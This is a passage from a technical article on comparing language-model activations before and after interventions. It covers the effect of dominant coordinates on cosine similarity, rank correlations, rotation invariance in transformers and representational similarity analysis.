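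Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predicted token probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between coordinates' influence on cosine similarity and their influence on predictions was milder.

A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between activations before and after an intervention. Suppose an activation has one coordinate equal to 30 and a hundred others equal to 1 or -1, so that its squared length is 900 + 100 = 1,000. If an intervention sets the large coordinate to zero, the cosine between the original and edited activations is √(100/1,000) = 0.32. If it instead replaces the hundred small coordinates with unrelated values, the cosine is 900/1,000 = 0.90. Where later layers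 make little use of the large coordinate, as in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the harmless edit therefore has a much lower cosine than the destructive one.

The dominant coordinates often responded to full stops or to the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first tokens of different texts was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens at other positions. Subtracting a single mean from all tokens would centre neither group, so a study that pools positions should either use a separate mean for first tokens or leave them out.

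### Nineteen encoders and nineteen metrics

Timkey and van Schijndel examined small, old models. Parupudi studied larger ones, up to 7 billion parameters, to find out when a different metric would do better than cosine. The 19 metrics in the study need no fitting and include Euclidean distance, the plain inner product, several distances that add up absolute differences, and a metric that compares the rank order of the two vectors' coordinates. The seven datasets contain sentence pairs labeled for how similar they are, or for whether one paraphrases or implies the other. For each combination of encoder, metric and dataset, Parupudi scored all the pairs and computed Spearman's rho between the scores and the labels.

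He called an encoder crowded if its most variable coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine encoders were crowded and ten were well spread.

| | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's average correlation with the labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative metric | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Gain from the rank-based metric alone | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| Change in cosine's correlation after removing ten top directions | +0.093 | -0.014 |

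No metric beat cosine by a useful margin on well-spread encoders, but on crowded ones the best alternative beat it in 87% of encoder-dataset combinations. Picking the best of several metrics after seeing the results inflates the gain, but the rank-based metric alone achieves nearly all of it. The metrics that improved on cosine limit the influence of a single large coordinate, either by replacing values with ranks or by adding absolute differences instead of squares. Euclidean distance, which squares differences, was slightly worse than cosine.

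GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and a gain of 0.148 from changing the metric. Across all 19 encoders, the share of variance in the top coordinate had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the gain, or 0.91 without GPT-2. The average random-pair cosine predicted the gain less well, at 0.69. This is because a constant offset raises all cosines together and leaves their order mostly intact, while a dominant coordinate that varies changes the order. RoBERTa has a higher random-pair cosine than Qwen2.5-7B (0.954 against 0.572), but Qwen gains more (0.067 against 0.057) because its top coordinate holds 15% of the variance and RoBERTa's holds 8%. E5-large has a random-pair cosine of 0.70, but its top coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, so it is among the encoders that don't benefit from other metrics.

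Parupudi also ruled out model size as the cause of the gains, since SFR-Embedding-Mistral is as large as Qwen2.5-7B but gained only 0.004. Vector length was not the cause either, since rescaling every vector to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001. Training did not fully explain the gains. E5-Mistral's vectors were crowded and it benefited from other metrics, although its developers had trained it with a cosine objective. Multilingual BERT, a plain language model, had well-spread vectors and did not benefit.

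To test whether the crowded directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the top principal directions, which are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. On crowded encoders, removing one reduced the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%, removing five reduced it by 76%, and removing ten reduced it by 87%. Cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. To check whether removing any ten directions would help, he also removed ten random ones, averaging over five draws for each encoder. This reduced the advantage by only 10%, from 0.055 to 0.049.

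The control is strong evidence that the crowded directions cause cosine's poor performance, although, as Parupudi says, removing a direction also removes anything else that lies along it. The repair is also only partial, since 0.417 is still well below the well-spread group's 0.602. His study compares different sentences, not one input before and after an intervention, so the 0.055 can't be used to estimate how far off a before-and-after cosine would be. But in both cases, a direction that holds much of the squared length dominates the inner product.

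### The cost of repairing a dominant coordinate

Besides removing top directions, researchers can standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel judged these corrections by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardising helped everywhere except in early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much for this to work. Removing the top seven principal directions did not help in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Comparing the ranks of coordinates helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

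In intervention studies, standardising can let a coordinate that later layers hardly use dominate the score. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 that moves by 0.1 has moved ten standard deviations, while one with a standard deviation of 10 that moves by 10 has moved only one. The first movement therefore counts for more, even if it barely affects the later layers. As with centring, both conditions need the same means and standard deviations, taken from the run without the intervention. Standardising each condition separately would hide an intervention that doubles a coordinate in every input.

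Removing the top directions is riskier when the intervention acts along them. On Parupudi's well-spread encoders, removing them slightly lowered cosine's correlation with the labels, which suggests that they carry useful information. In Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiment, turning activations towards high-variance directions raised perplexity about twice as much as turning them towards random ones. A score computed without these directions would miss some of the most damaging edits. Timkey and van Schijndel's result for GPT-2 and XLNet seems to point the other way, but it concerns single coordinates in the final layers of two older models. Even there, they report that zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. Researchers have to test whether a large direction matters to the output in the network and layer they are studying.

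Anisotropy makes activations awkward to compare by cosine, but it isn't necessarily a defect in the network. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three language models on nine tasks, adding a term to the training objective that can make activations more or less isotropic. Making them less isotropic improved results on most of the tasks.

Cosine similarity can still be useful when anisotropy is strong. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) used cosine similarity between a speech model's activations to search for spoken words in 1,000 Spanish recordings. Each word occurred in ten of the recordings. At the best layer, 55% of the top ten results contained the word, against 17% for conventional sound features, although one of the ten was the recording that the query came from. The search still worked in the last layers,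 where nearly all cosines were almost equal. This fits the offset arithmetic, in which the small gap between cosines of 0.994 and 0.991 reflects a real difference in the individual parts. The order of the cosines can therefore be informative even when their absolute size is not, but a statement such as "the cosine stayed above 0.99" relies on the absolute size.

Cosine also varies with how common a word is, which complicates comparing averages across different sets of texts. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words. Among the most frequent tenth of their examples, people judged that the word had the same meaning in 54% of the pairs, while a cosine threshold tuned on other examples classified 25% that way.

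### Scales that leave every prediction unchanged

Standardising rescales each coordinate, which assumes that the original scales were wrong. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses recommender models, some of which have no right scale. These models give every user and every item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two. For a user (3, 1) and the items (1, 1) and (1, -1), the predictions are 4 and 2. Dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 and multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 changes the user to (1, 1) and the items to (3, 1) and (3, -1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but this is the same stretch as in the earlier example, and it raises the cosine between the items from 0 to 0.8.

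Rescaling the coordinates by any set of positive factors leaves the predictions unchanged, so the same predictions can come with many different cosines. When the model has as many coordinates as items, one permissible choice of factors gives a cosine of 0 between every pair of different items. In a simulation by Steck and colleagues with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three permissible rescalings of one trained model gave very different item cosines.

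The penalty that training places on large values determines whether the scales of the vectors are fixed. If the penalty applies only to the product of the matrices that produce the user and item vectors, stretching one matrix and shrinking the other to compensate leaves the penalty unchanged, so the scales are arbitrary. If it applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, training determines one set of scales, and the vectors are unique apart from rotations, which do not affect the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these scales are the best ones for judging similarity.

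Bouhsine argues for training with vectors of length 1 because stretching the coordinates would then change the lengths. This argument holds only if the items are varied enough. If the only items are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71), multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, -0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, since its length would become 1.22. Real catalogues have thousands of items, so the argument holds for them in practice.

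It does not cover the hidden layers of a language model. Even sentence encoders and image-text models such as CLIP, which train with vectors of length 1, normalise only their final output vectors. Bouhsine himself says the warning still applies to deep networks, because techniques such as dropout and weight decay can each favour different scales at each layer. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Neither paper tests a deep network, but for transformers we can answer part of the question from the architecture.

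### Rotations of the residual stream

Most current language models use a step called RMSNorm to rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer. Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. For example, tripling the first coordinate triples the length of (1, 0) but doesn't change the length of (0, 1). The next layer's weights can undo the stretch, but not a change in length that varies from input to input. So in general, adjusting the weights can't keep the outputs the same after such a stretch, and the freedom to rescale coordinates that Steck and colleagues found doesn't exist in the residual stream.

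Rotation is different because it preserves lengths, so rotating a vector and then dividing by its length gives the same result as dividing first. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) used this to prove that a network's activations can be rotated without changing its outputs. They first merge RMSNorm's learned scale for each coordinate into the next weights, then rotate all the token embeddings. Every layer undoes the rotation when it takes in the stream and applies it again to what it adds, and a last step undoes it before the final token scores. All these steps are matrix multiplications, so they can be merged into the existing weights. The new network has different weights and activations but exactly the same outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues chose rotations that line up the coordinates with the principal directions, then deleted the least variable coordinates.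 They removed a quarter of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on the test tasks.

Applying the theorem to a model with LayerNorm takes an extra step. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, and an arbitrary rotation would move that direction. Merging the subtraction into the neighbouring weights gives an equivalent model with RMSNorm, to which the theorem applies.

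Cosine similarity does not change under rotation, so the cosine between two residual stream vectors from one model, even from different layers, is the same in every rotated copy of that model. The score is therefore well defined as a property of the model rather than of one arbitrary version of its weights, but it is not necessarily relevant to the outputs.

Dominant coordinates, by contrast, depend on the rotation. A suitable rotation turns (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length but no dominant coordinate. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models in this way to remove outliers, so that the models can run with 4-bit numbers. The rotation leaves cosines unchanged, so unrelated inputs look as similar as before, even though no single coordinate accounts for the similarity any more. Standardising or ranking the coordinates, however, will generally give different scores for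 the original and rotated models, although their outputs are identical. Subtracting the mean or removing principal directions gives the same scores for both. Parupudi's results suggest that his finding did not depend on the choice of coordinates, since the share of variance along the top principal direction, which no rotation can change, predicted the gain about as well as the share in the top coordinate (0.94 against 0.95).

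Attention layers also have arbitrary scales. Attention gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and the inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information passes between them. Multiplying a coordinate of all queries by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of all keys by 3 leaves these inner products unchanged, just as with users and items. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed inner product between query vectors stays the same under all such changes. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, which allows fewer of these changes but does not rule them all out. A cosine of 0.8 between a query vector before and after an intervention could therefore be 0.5 in an equivalent copy of the model. Comparing the inner products of queries and keys avoids the problem, because they are the same in every equivalent copy.

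### Choosing a different inner product

A more ambitious fix is to replace the inner product. The ordinary inner product weights all coordinates equally, while the general form xᵀMy uses a matrix M to set the weight of each coordinate and each pair of coordinates. If M weights the first coordinate nine times as heavily as the second, the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, -1) is (9 - 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, rather than 0. Tripling the first coordinate of both vectors gives the same result. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is also equivalent to choosing a particular M.

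Park and colleagues proposed choosing M to define a causal inner product, under which two concept directions are at right angles if the concepts can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They estimate M from the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. If someone stretches the final activations and adjusts these vectors to match, M changes too and the resulting cosines stay the same, which would remove the dependence on arbitrary scales.

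The evidence that this inner product captures something about meaning is weaker than it first appeared. Park and colleagues reported that the directions of independent concepts are nearly at right angles under it. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes a later finding that even random concepts can be nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions. Since chance alone can produce a cosine near zero, such a result cannot confirm the choice of M. The inner product is also limited in practice for interventions, because the token-scoring vectors act on the last layer's output. They do not determine how to weight directions at layer 13, which comes before more than half the network.

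### Separately trained models

The rotation theorem implies that the cosine similarity between two models' activations can depend entirely on a rotation that leaves the computation unchanged. Take a language model and a copy in which every residual stream vector has its sign reversed, with the weights adjusted to match. Reversing all signs preserves lengths, so the theorem applies and the two models give identical outputs, but the cosine between their activations for the same input is -1. For a copy rotated at random, the cosines would scatter around 0, with a spread of about 1/64 for 4,096 coordinates.

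Nothing makes two models trained from different random starting points settle on the same rotation. Coordinate 17 in one has no particular connection with coordinate 17 in the other, so the raw cosine between their activations has no definite meaning. The models may also have different numbers of coordinates. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), the same symmetry makes it possible to widen a transformer's residual stream without changing what it computes. The cosine between the original's activations and the widened copy's is undefined because the vectors have different lengths.

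Mismatched coordinates are less of a concern when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so their coordinates initially agree, and there is little reason to expect moderate fine-tuning to rotate them much. It was therefore reasonable for Panickssery and colleagues to compare steering vectors from the chat and base versions of Llama 2. The longer the fine-tuning lasts, the less safe it is to assume that the coordinates still match.

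To compare separately trained models of the same width, a researcher first has to fit an alignment, such as the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's for the same inputs. This rotation can overfit, because in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. Suppose 50 inputs have activations of equal length that are at right angles to one another within each model. Some rotation then maps each activation in the first model exactly onto the second model's activation for the same input, so the average cosine is 1. It would also be 1 if the researcher had paired the inputs at random. Researchers can address this by fitting the rotation on one set of inputs and computing the cosines on another. Allowing any invertible linear map instead of a rotation makes overfitting easier, and because such maps do not preserve angles, the resulting cosine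 depends on the map as well as on the models.

Alignment also brings back the problem of the shared offset. If both models have activations like those at the start of this section, with 99 parts offset to one part individual content, a rotation that only lines up the two offsets gives an average cosine of about 0.99, even on new inputs. The researcher therefore has to subtract each model's mean before fitting the rotation. Separate means are appropriate here because two unrelated models have no common origin to preserve.

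## Spearman's rho and the three things it is computed over

Cosine similarity multiplies values, so one very large value can determine the result. Spearman's rho limits this by replacing each value in a list with its rank, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and then taking the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks:

ρ = Σ(a_i - m)(b_i - m) / √(Σ(a_i - m)² × Σ(b_i - m)²)

Here a_i and b_i are the ranks of item i in the two lists, and m = (n + 1)/2 is the average rank. Since a Pearson correlation is a cosine taken after subtracting each list's average, rho is also a cosine, between centred ranks. If neither list contains equal values, the formula simplifies to

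ρ = 1 - 6Σd_i²/(n(n² - 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of item i. For example, the lists (2, 3, 5, 9, 30) and (1, 6, 4, 20, 8) have ranks (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (1, 3, 2, 5, 4). Four items differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

Equal values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In (0, 0, 3, 7), the two zeros occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The simplified formula is not exact when values are tied, so a researcher has to use the full one.

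Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the number of pairs of items that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, two of the ten pairs are reversed, so tau is (8 - 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, 0.6 always means that 80% of pairs keep their order. Rho squares the differences in rank, so it gives more weight to items that move a long way. If the lowest of five items jumps to the top and the others each drop one place, rho is 0 but tau is 0.2. A threshold chosen for one therefore doesn't apply to the other.

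### What ranking keeps and discards

Raising the 30 in the first list to 3,000 leaves rho at 0.8, because that item already had the highest rank. The Pearson correlation of the values themselves falls from 0.23 to 0.02. Rescaling a whole list in a way that preserves order, such as taking logarithms of positive values, also leaves rho unchanged.

The drawback is that rho ignores the size of differences. Swapping the first two values of (1, 1.01, 5) gives a vector whose cosine with the original is above 0.9999, while swapping the last two gives a cosine of 0.41. Rho is 0.5 in both cases, because each swap exchanges two neighbours in the ranking. Rho can also be 1 after an intervention multiplies the largest value by a thousand.

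### Three calculations that share a symbol

In a paper on interventions, "ρ = 0.8" may be a correlation over coordinates, pairs of inputs, or whole experimental conditions. All three correlations could be computed from the steering experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 50 test questions.

| One data point | Number of data points | What rho = 0.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinate of an activation vector, with its value before and after steering | 4,096 | Coordinates that were high relative to the rest of the vector are mostly still high |
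| A pair of questions, with the distance between them before and after steering | 1,225 | Pairs that were far apart are mostly still far apart |
| A layer where the researcher steers, with its similarity score and the resulting probability of a corrigible answer | 32 | Steering at layers with higher similarity scores mostly gives a higher probability |

The three values of rho can differ widely within one experiment. At the layer of insertion, steering leaves all straight-line distances between questions unchanged, so rho over pairs is exactly 1. Rho over coordinates will usually be lower, because the added vector raises some coordinates and lowers others. Rho over layers also depends on the answers, so the other two values don't determine it.

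The strength of the evidence from a rho of 0.8 also depends on the number of data points. If a researcher compares five doses instead of 32 layers, 8 of the 120 possible orders give a rho of at least 0.8, so a value that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. For 4,096 unrelated coordinates, it is practically impossible.

One study of language models uses all three kinds of comparison. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few solved examples followed by a description of an everyday object, and asked for the matching word. They measured how similar two concepts were within a model by computing Spearman's rho over the coordinates of the two activation vectors. They entered these values in a table for each model and compared tables by computing Spearman's rho over pairs of concepts. Finally,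 they related each model's agreement with LLaMA3-70B to its accuracy at naming the concepts, and reported a correlation across models, also written ρ, of 0.870. Models whose tables resembled LLaMA3-70B's therefore tended to be more accurate, but this correlation does not measure how similar any of the tables were.

### Cosine, Pearson and Spearman over coordinates

The case for ranking coordinates comes mainly from work on word vectors. In *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) treated a word's vector of 300 numbers as 300 measurements of one quantity, and compared two words by correlating their measurements. They studied the widely used GloVe, fastText and word2vec vectors.

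Pearson correlation equals cosine similarity when the coordinates of each vector average zero, because subtracting the average then changes nothing. Zhelezniak and colleagues found that the average was close to zero for nearly every word, with only 0.03% of the averages above 0.05 in absolute value, so cosine and Pearson gave almost the same results on every test. But Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and most GloVe vectors have a few coordinates far from the rest. The researchers tested whether each vector's coordinates followed a normal distribution and proposed rank correlation for the vectors that did not.

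They then compared the measures on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. The scores below are correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for the 2016 edition of a standard test.

| Word vectors | Sentence vectors that passed the normality test | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0% | 51.4 | 51.4 | 62.1 |
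| fastText | 0% | 64.3 | 64.3 | 73.0 |
| word2vec | 96% | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Ranking helped a great deal where coordinates were extreme and made no difference where they were not. This is expected, because for two normally distributed lists with Pearson correlation r, rho is (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which never differs from r by more than 0.02. More surprisingly, FastText's sentence vectors failed the normality test even though most of its individual word vectors passed. Ranking gave little or no benefit when comparing single words. The sentence vectors failed because very common words such as "the" tend to have extreme coordinates and occur in almost every sentence. Averaging can therefore produce the extreme coordinates that ranking corrects for, which matters for steering vectors too, since most of them are averages.

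Ranking did not always help, even with GloVe. On one of the 2012 sets of sentence pairs, cosine scored 42.6 and Spearman 35.9. Clipping is a compromise that pulls the most extreme coordinates in to a set limit and leaves the rest unchanged, so the size of ordinary differences still counts. Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Correlations between Word Vector Sets*, recommend it as an alternative to ranks. They also report that Pearson did considerably better than cosine when sentence vectors took the largest value at each coordinate instead of the average, so that their coordinates no longer averaged zero.

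The activations of language models mostly resemble ordinary word vectors in this respect. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between each residual stream vector and (1, 1, …, 1). An angle of 90 degrees means the coordinates average zero. The mean angle was within 1.3 degrees of 90 in six of the models, including Llama-2-7B, and 101 degrees in GPT-2 XL. For two vectors at these mean angles, cosine and Pearson differ by less than 0.001 in the six models and by at most 0.08 in GPT-2 XL. Any large gap between cosine and Spearman in the six models must therefore come mainly from the ranking, not from subtracting the average.

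The gap can be very large when one coordinate dominates. An example is the earlier activation with one coordinate equal to 30, fifty equal to 1, and fifty equal to -1.

| Intervention | Cosine similarity | Spearman's rho over coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Set the large coordinate to zero | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Replace the hundred small coordinates with unrelated values of 1 or -1 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Rho treats the large coordinate as one item among 101, so it leads to the opposite conclusion from cosine. Rho is the better guide to what the intervention destroyed if later layers make little use of that coordinate, and cosine is better if they depend on it. Rho also gives full weight to the order of coordinates close to zero, where a tiny change can move a coordinate by hundreds of ranks in a high-dimensional vector.

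### Rotating the axes changes the ranks

A list of coordinates has an order only relative to a set of axes. The vectors (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) have opposite orders, so their rho is -1. Their cosine similarity is 10/14 = 0.714. Now rotate the first two coordinates of both vectors by 45 degrees, which replaces a and b with (a - b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2:

| | First vector | Second vector | Ranks | Rho | Cosine |
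|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) | -1 | 0.714 |
| After rotation | (0.71, 3.54, 1) | (-0.71, 2.12, 3) | (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.714 |

Rho has gone from complete disagreement to moderate agreement, while the cosine has not changed.

Spearman's rho over coordinates can change when the residual stream is rotated, even though a model and its rotated copies give identical outputs. Its value therefore depends on which copy is used as well as on the effect of the intervention.

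In a typical copy, rho is close to the cosine. A random rotation makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of all the old ones, and with thousands of coordinates such sums are close to normally distributed. The correlation between the new coordinates of the two vectors is approximately their cosine similarity, so by the arcsine formula rho is also close to the cosine. In the example with the large coordinate, the values of 0.98 and 0.04 would average about 0.30 and 0.89 over random rotations. So when rho over coordinates differs clearly from cosine in the residual stream, the difference comes from how the vectors lie relative to the stored axes.

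The stored axes may still not be entirely arbitrary. Randomly oriented axes would almost never concentrate variance in one coordinate as strongly as Parupudi found in GPT-2. Training evidently gives some axes a special role, even though the architecture would allow any rotation. Rank correlation can benefit from this, as it did on his crowded encoders. But a researcher who uses it on the residual stream is relying on a property of that particular trained model, and should report the cosine as well. Xu and colleagues' similarity measure ranks the coordinates of activations from the next-to-last layer, where this objection applies, but they also report results with cosine similarity.

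### Layers whose units have a meaning

In some layers, a rotation would change what the network computes. Many networks apply ReLU to each coordinate separately, replacing negative values with zero. ReLU turns (1, -1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, -1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, -1). The results differ, so such a layer has preferred axes, and researchers can ask which of its coordinates, or units, respond to an input. Units have an even clearer meaning in the last layer of an image classifier, where each one gives the score for one class.

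*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used rank correlation over units to test feature visualisations, which are synthetic images generated to activate a chosen unit strongly. People use these images to judge what the unit detects. If an image generated for the "cat" unit represents how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues computed Spearman's rho between the two sets of activations at each layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

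The similarity was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the synthetic images resembled photographs of their own class no more than photographs of other classes resembled one another. The similarity rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion, so the finding does not depend on using ranks.

Ties matter in ReLU layers because many units can be exactly zero. Suppose the same 90 of 100 units are zero for two inputs, and the other ten are active for both but in reversed order. The zeros share rank 45.5, far below the active units, so rho is 0.99. If the two inputs instead activate separate sets of ten units, rho is -0.11. With so many zeros, rho mainly measures whether the same units are active and barely depends on how strongly each one responds.

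Even units with a clear meaning may have arbitrary scales. In a plain ReLU layer, multiplying the weights into a unit by 4 and dividing the weights out of it by 4 makes the unit's activation four times as large without changing the network's outputs. Doing this to the third unit changes (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 12). Rho rises from -1 to 0.5, and the cosine from 0.714 to 0.84. Rho stays the same when a whole vector is rescaled, but it can change when units are rescaled by different factors.

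This freedom disappears at the final token scores of a language model, because the model compares these scores with one another. Their order has a clear meaning, but rho weights every token in the vocabulary equally. If steering swaps the two highest-scoring of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and leaves the rest in place, the model's preferred answer changes, but rho stays within a trillionth of 1. If a researcher ranks only the scores for the answers A and B, rho is -1 if steering reversed their order and 1 if it did not.

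## Rank correlation between dissimilarity matrices

Rotating a representation can change the ranks of its coordinates, but it leaves the distances between activation vectors unchanged. Representational similarity analysis therefore ranks distances instead of coordinates. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to test computational models against brain recordings, because nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron or which point in a brain scan. By comparing dissimilarity matrices, a researcher can check whether two images that produce very different activity in the brain also do so in the model, without matching any units.

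### From activations to two lists of distances

For an intervention, the two lists hold the distances between every pair of inputs without and with it, at one layer and position, and Spearman's rho between them is the score. This score depends on the distance measure. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, name Euclidean distance and one minus the Pearson correlation among the popular choices. Studies of language models often use one minus the cosine. These measures ignore different changes:

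| Change to the activations | Euclidean distances | One minus cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them together | Same | Same |
| Add one vector to all of them | Same | Usually different |
| Double all of them | Doubled, in the same order | Same |
| Rescale each by its own factor | Usually different | Same |

The rho of exactly 1 for steering at layer 13 usually does not hold with cosine distances. If a methods section mentions only "representational similarity analysis", readers cannot tell whether cosine distances were used.

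Neither measure requires the two representations to share coordinates. For 50 questions, a model with 4,096 numbers per activation and one with 1,536 both give 1,225 distances, and so do two layers of one model. *Representational geometry*, a later paper on the method, calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Both measures give a rho of 1 between the original model and the copy with all signs reversed, although their cosine is -1. Separately trained models can also be compared without fitting a rotation, which avoids the overfitting that comes from fitting one.

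### Why ranks became customary

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation because brain scanners record neural activity only indirectly. If the recorded signal distorts the underlying distances, a correct model may predict the order of the measured distances but not their sizes. The distortion would then lower the model's Pearson correlation.

This reason does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers can read the activations directly. Ranks still have a practical advantage because some choices of distance don't affect them. Euclidean and squared Euclidean distances give the same ranks, as do the angle and one minus the cosine. Switching between the two measures in either pair therefore leaves rho unchanged, but it can change the Pearson correlation.

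Nili and colleagues found that Spearman's rho can be higher for a simplified model that predicts many equal distances than for the true model. When models predict such ties, they recommend Kendall's tau in the form defined earlier, which divides by all pairs, including tied ones. Interventions can also produce ties, for instance by giving different inputs identical representations.

### Two cases with four inputs

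Four inputs give six pairwise distances, few enough to work through by hand. In one example, the inputs' activations lie on a line at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and an intervention divides them all by ten. In another, the activations are almost equally far apart, and an intervention reverses the order of the distances.

| Pair of inputs | First case, before | First case, after | Second case, before | Second case, after |
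|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Spearman's rho | | 1 | | -1 |

Rho is 1 in the first case although every distance shrank tenfold, and -1 in the second although no distance changed by more than 0.05. Pearson correlation also gives 1 and -1. Both correlations subtract each list's average and divide by its spread, so they do not reflect the overall size of the distances. A researcher can recover that information by reporting the average distance before and after the intervention. The average falls from 3.83 to 0.38 in the first case and stays at 0.525 in the second.

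The second case can occur in practice because unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles. The distances between them are therefore nearly equal, and small disturbances can reorder them. When the original distances had little spread, a low rho is weak evidence of a large change.

Whether shrinkage matters depends on how it happens. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, -1) are a distance of 2 apart. Dividing both by ten gives (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1), and the next layer's normalisation undoes this change. Pulling both towards their mean gives (10, 0.1) and (10, -0.1), which normalisation does not undo. The Euclidean distance is 0.2 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two interventions, but cosine distance can because only the second changes the angle between the activations.

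### Categories that carry the correlation

Rho describes the arrangement of the whole set of inputs, so the choice of set can determine the score. Suppose half the test inputs are animals and half are vehicles, and that before and after an intervention every distance within a category is smaller than every distance between categories. Suppose also that the intervention completely scrambles the order of distances within each of these two groups of pairs. If a share p of the pairs lies within categories, the expected rho is approximately

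ρ ≈ 3p(1 - p)

For 25 animals and 25 vehicles, 600 of the 1,225 pairs lie within a category, so p is 0.49 and rho is about 0.75. This value would suggest that the representation was substantially preserved, even if the intervention had destroyed every distinction among the animals and among the vehicles. Computing rho separately for pairs within a category would reveal the loss, because it would be near zero here.

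The opposite problem occurs when an intervention affects only a few inputs. If it changes the representation of only one of 50 questions, it affects 49 of the 1,225 distances. Even if those 49 go from being the smallest distances to the largest, rho is still 0.77. A researcher looking for a narrow effect therefore has to choose inputs where it should appear.

Two networks can also agree on a category structure while using different features to recognise the categories. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary pictures from ten categories, and others on the same pictures with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the added pixel classified perfectly when it was present and near chance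 when it was absent, so they had learned to rely on it.

In one training set, the researchers arranged the pixel positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart. On pictures with the pixel, the network trained on this set was about as similar to the ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other. Networks trained with unrelated or reversed pixel arrangements were much less similar to the ordinary network. On pictures without the pixel, all of these networks had low similarity to the ordinary one.

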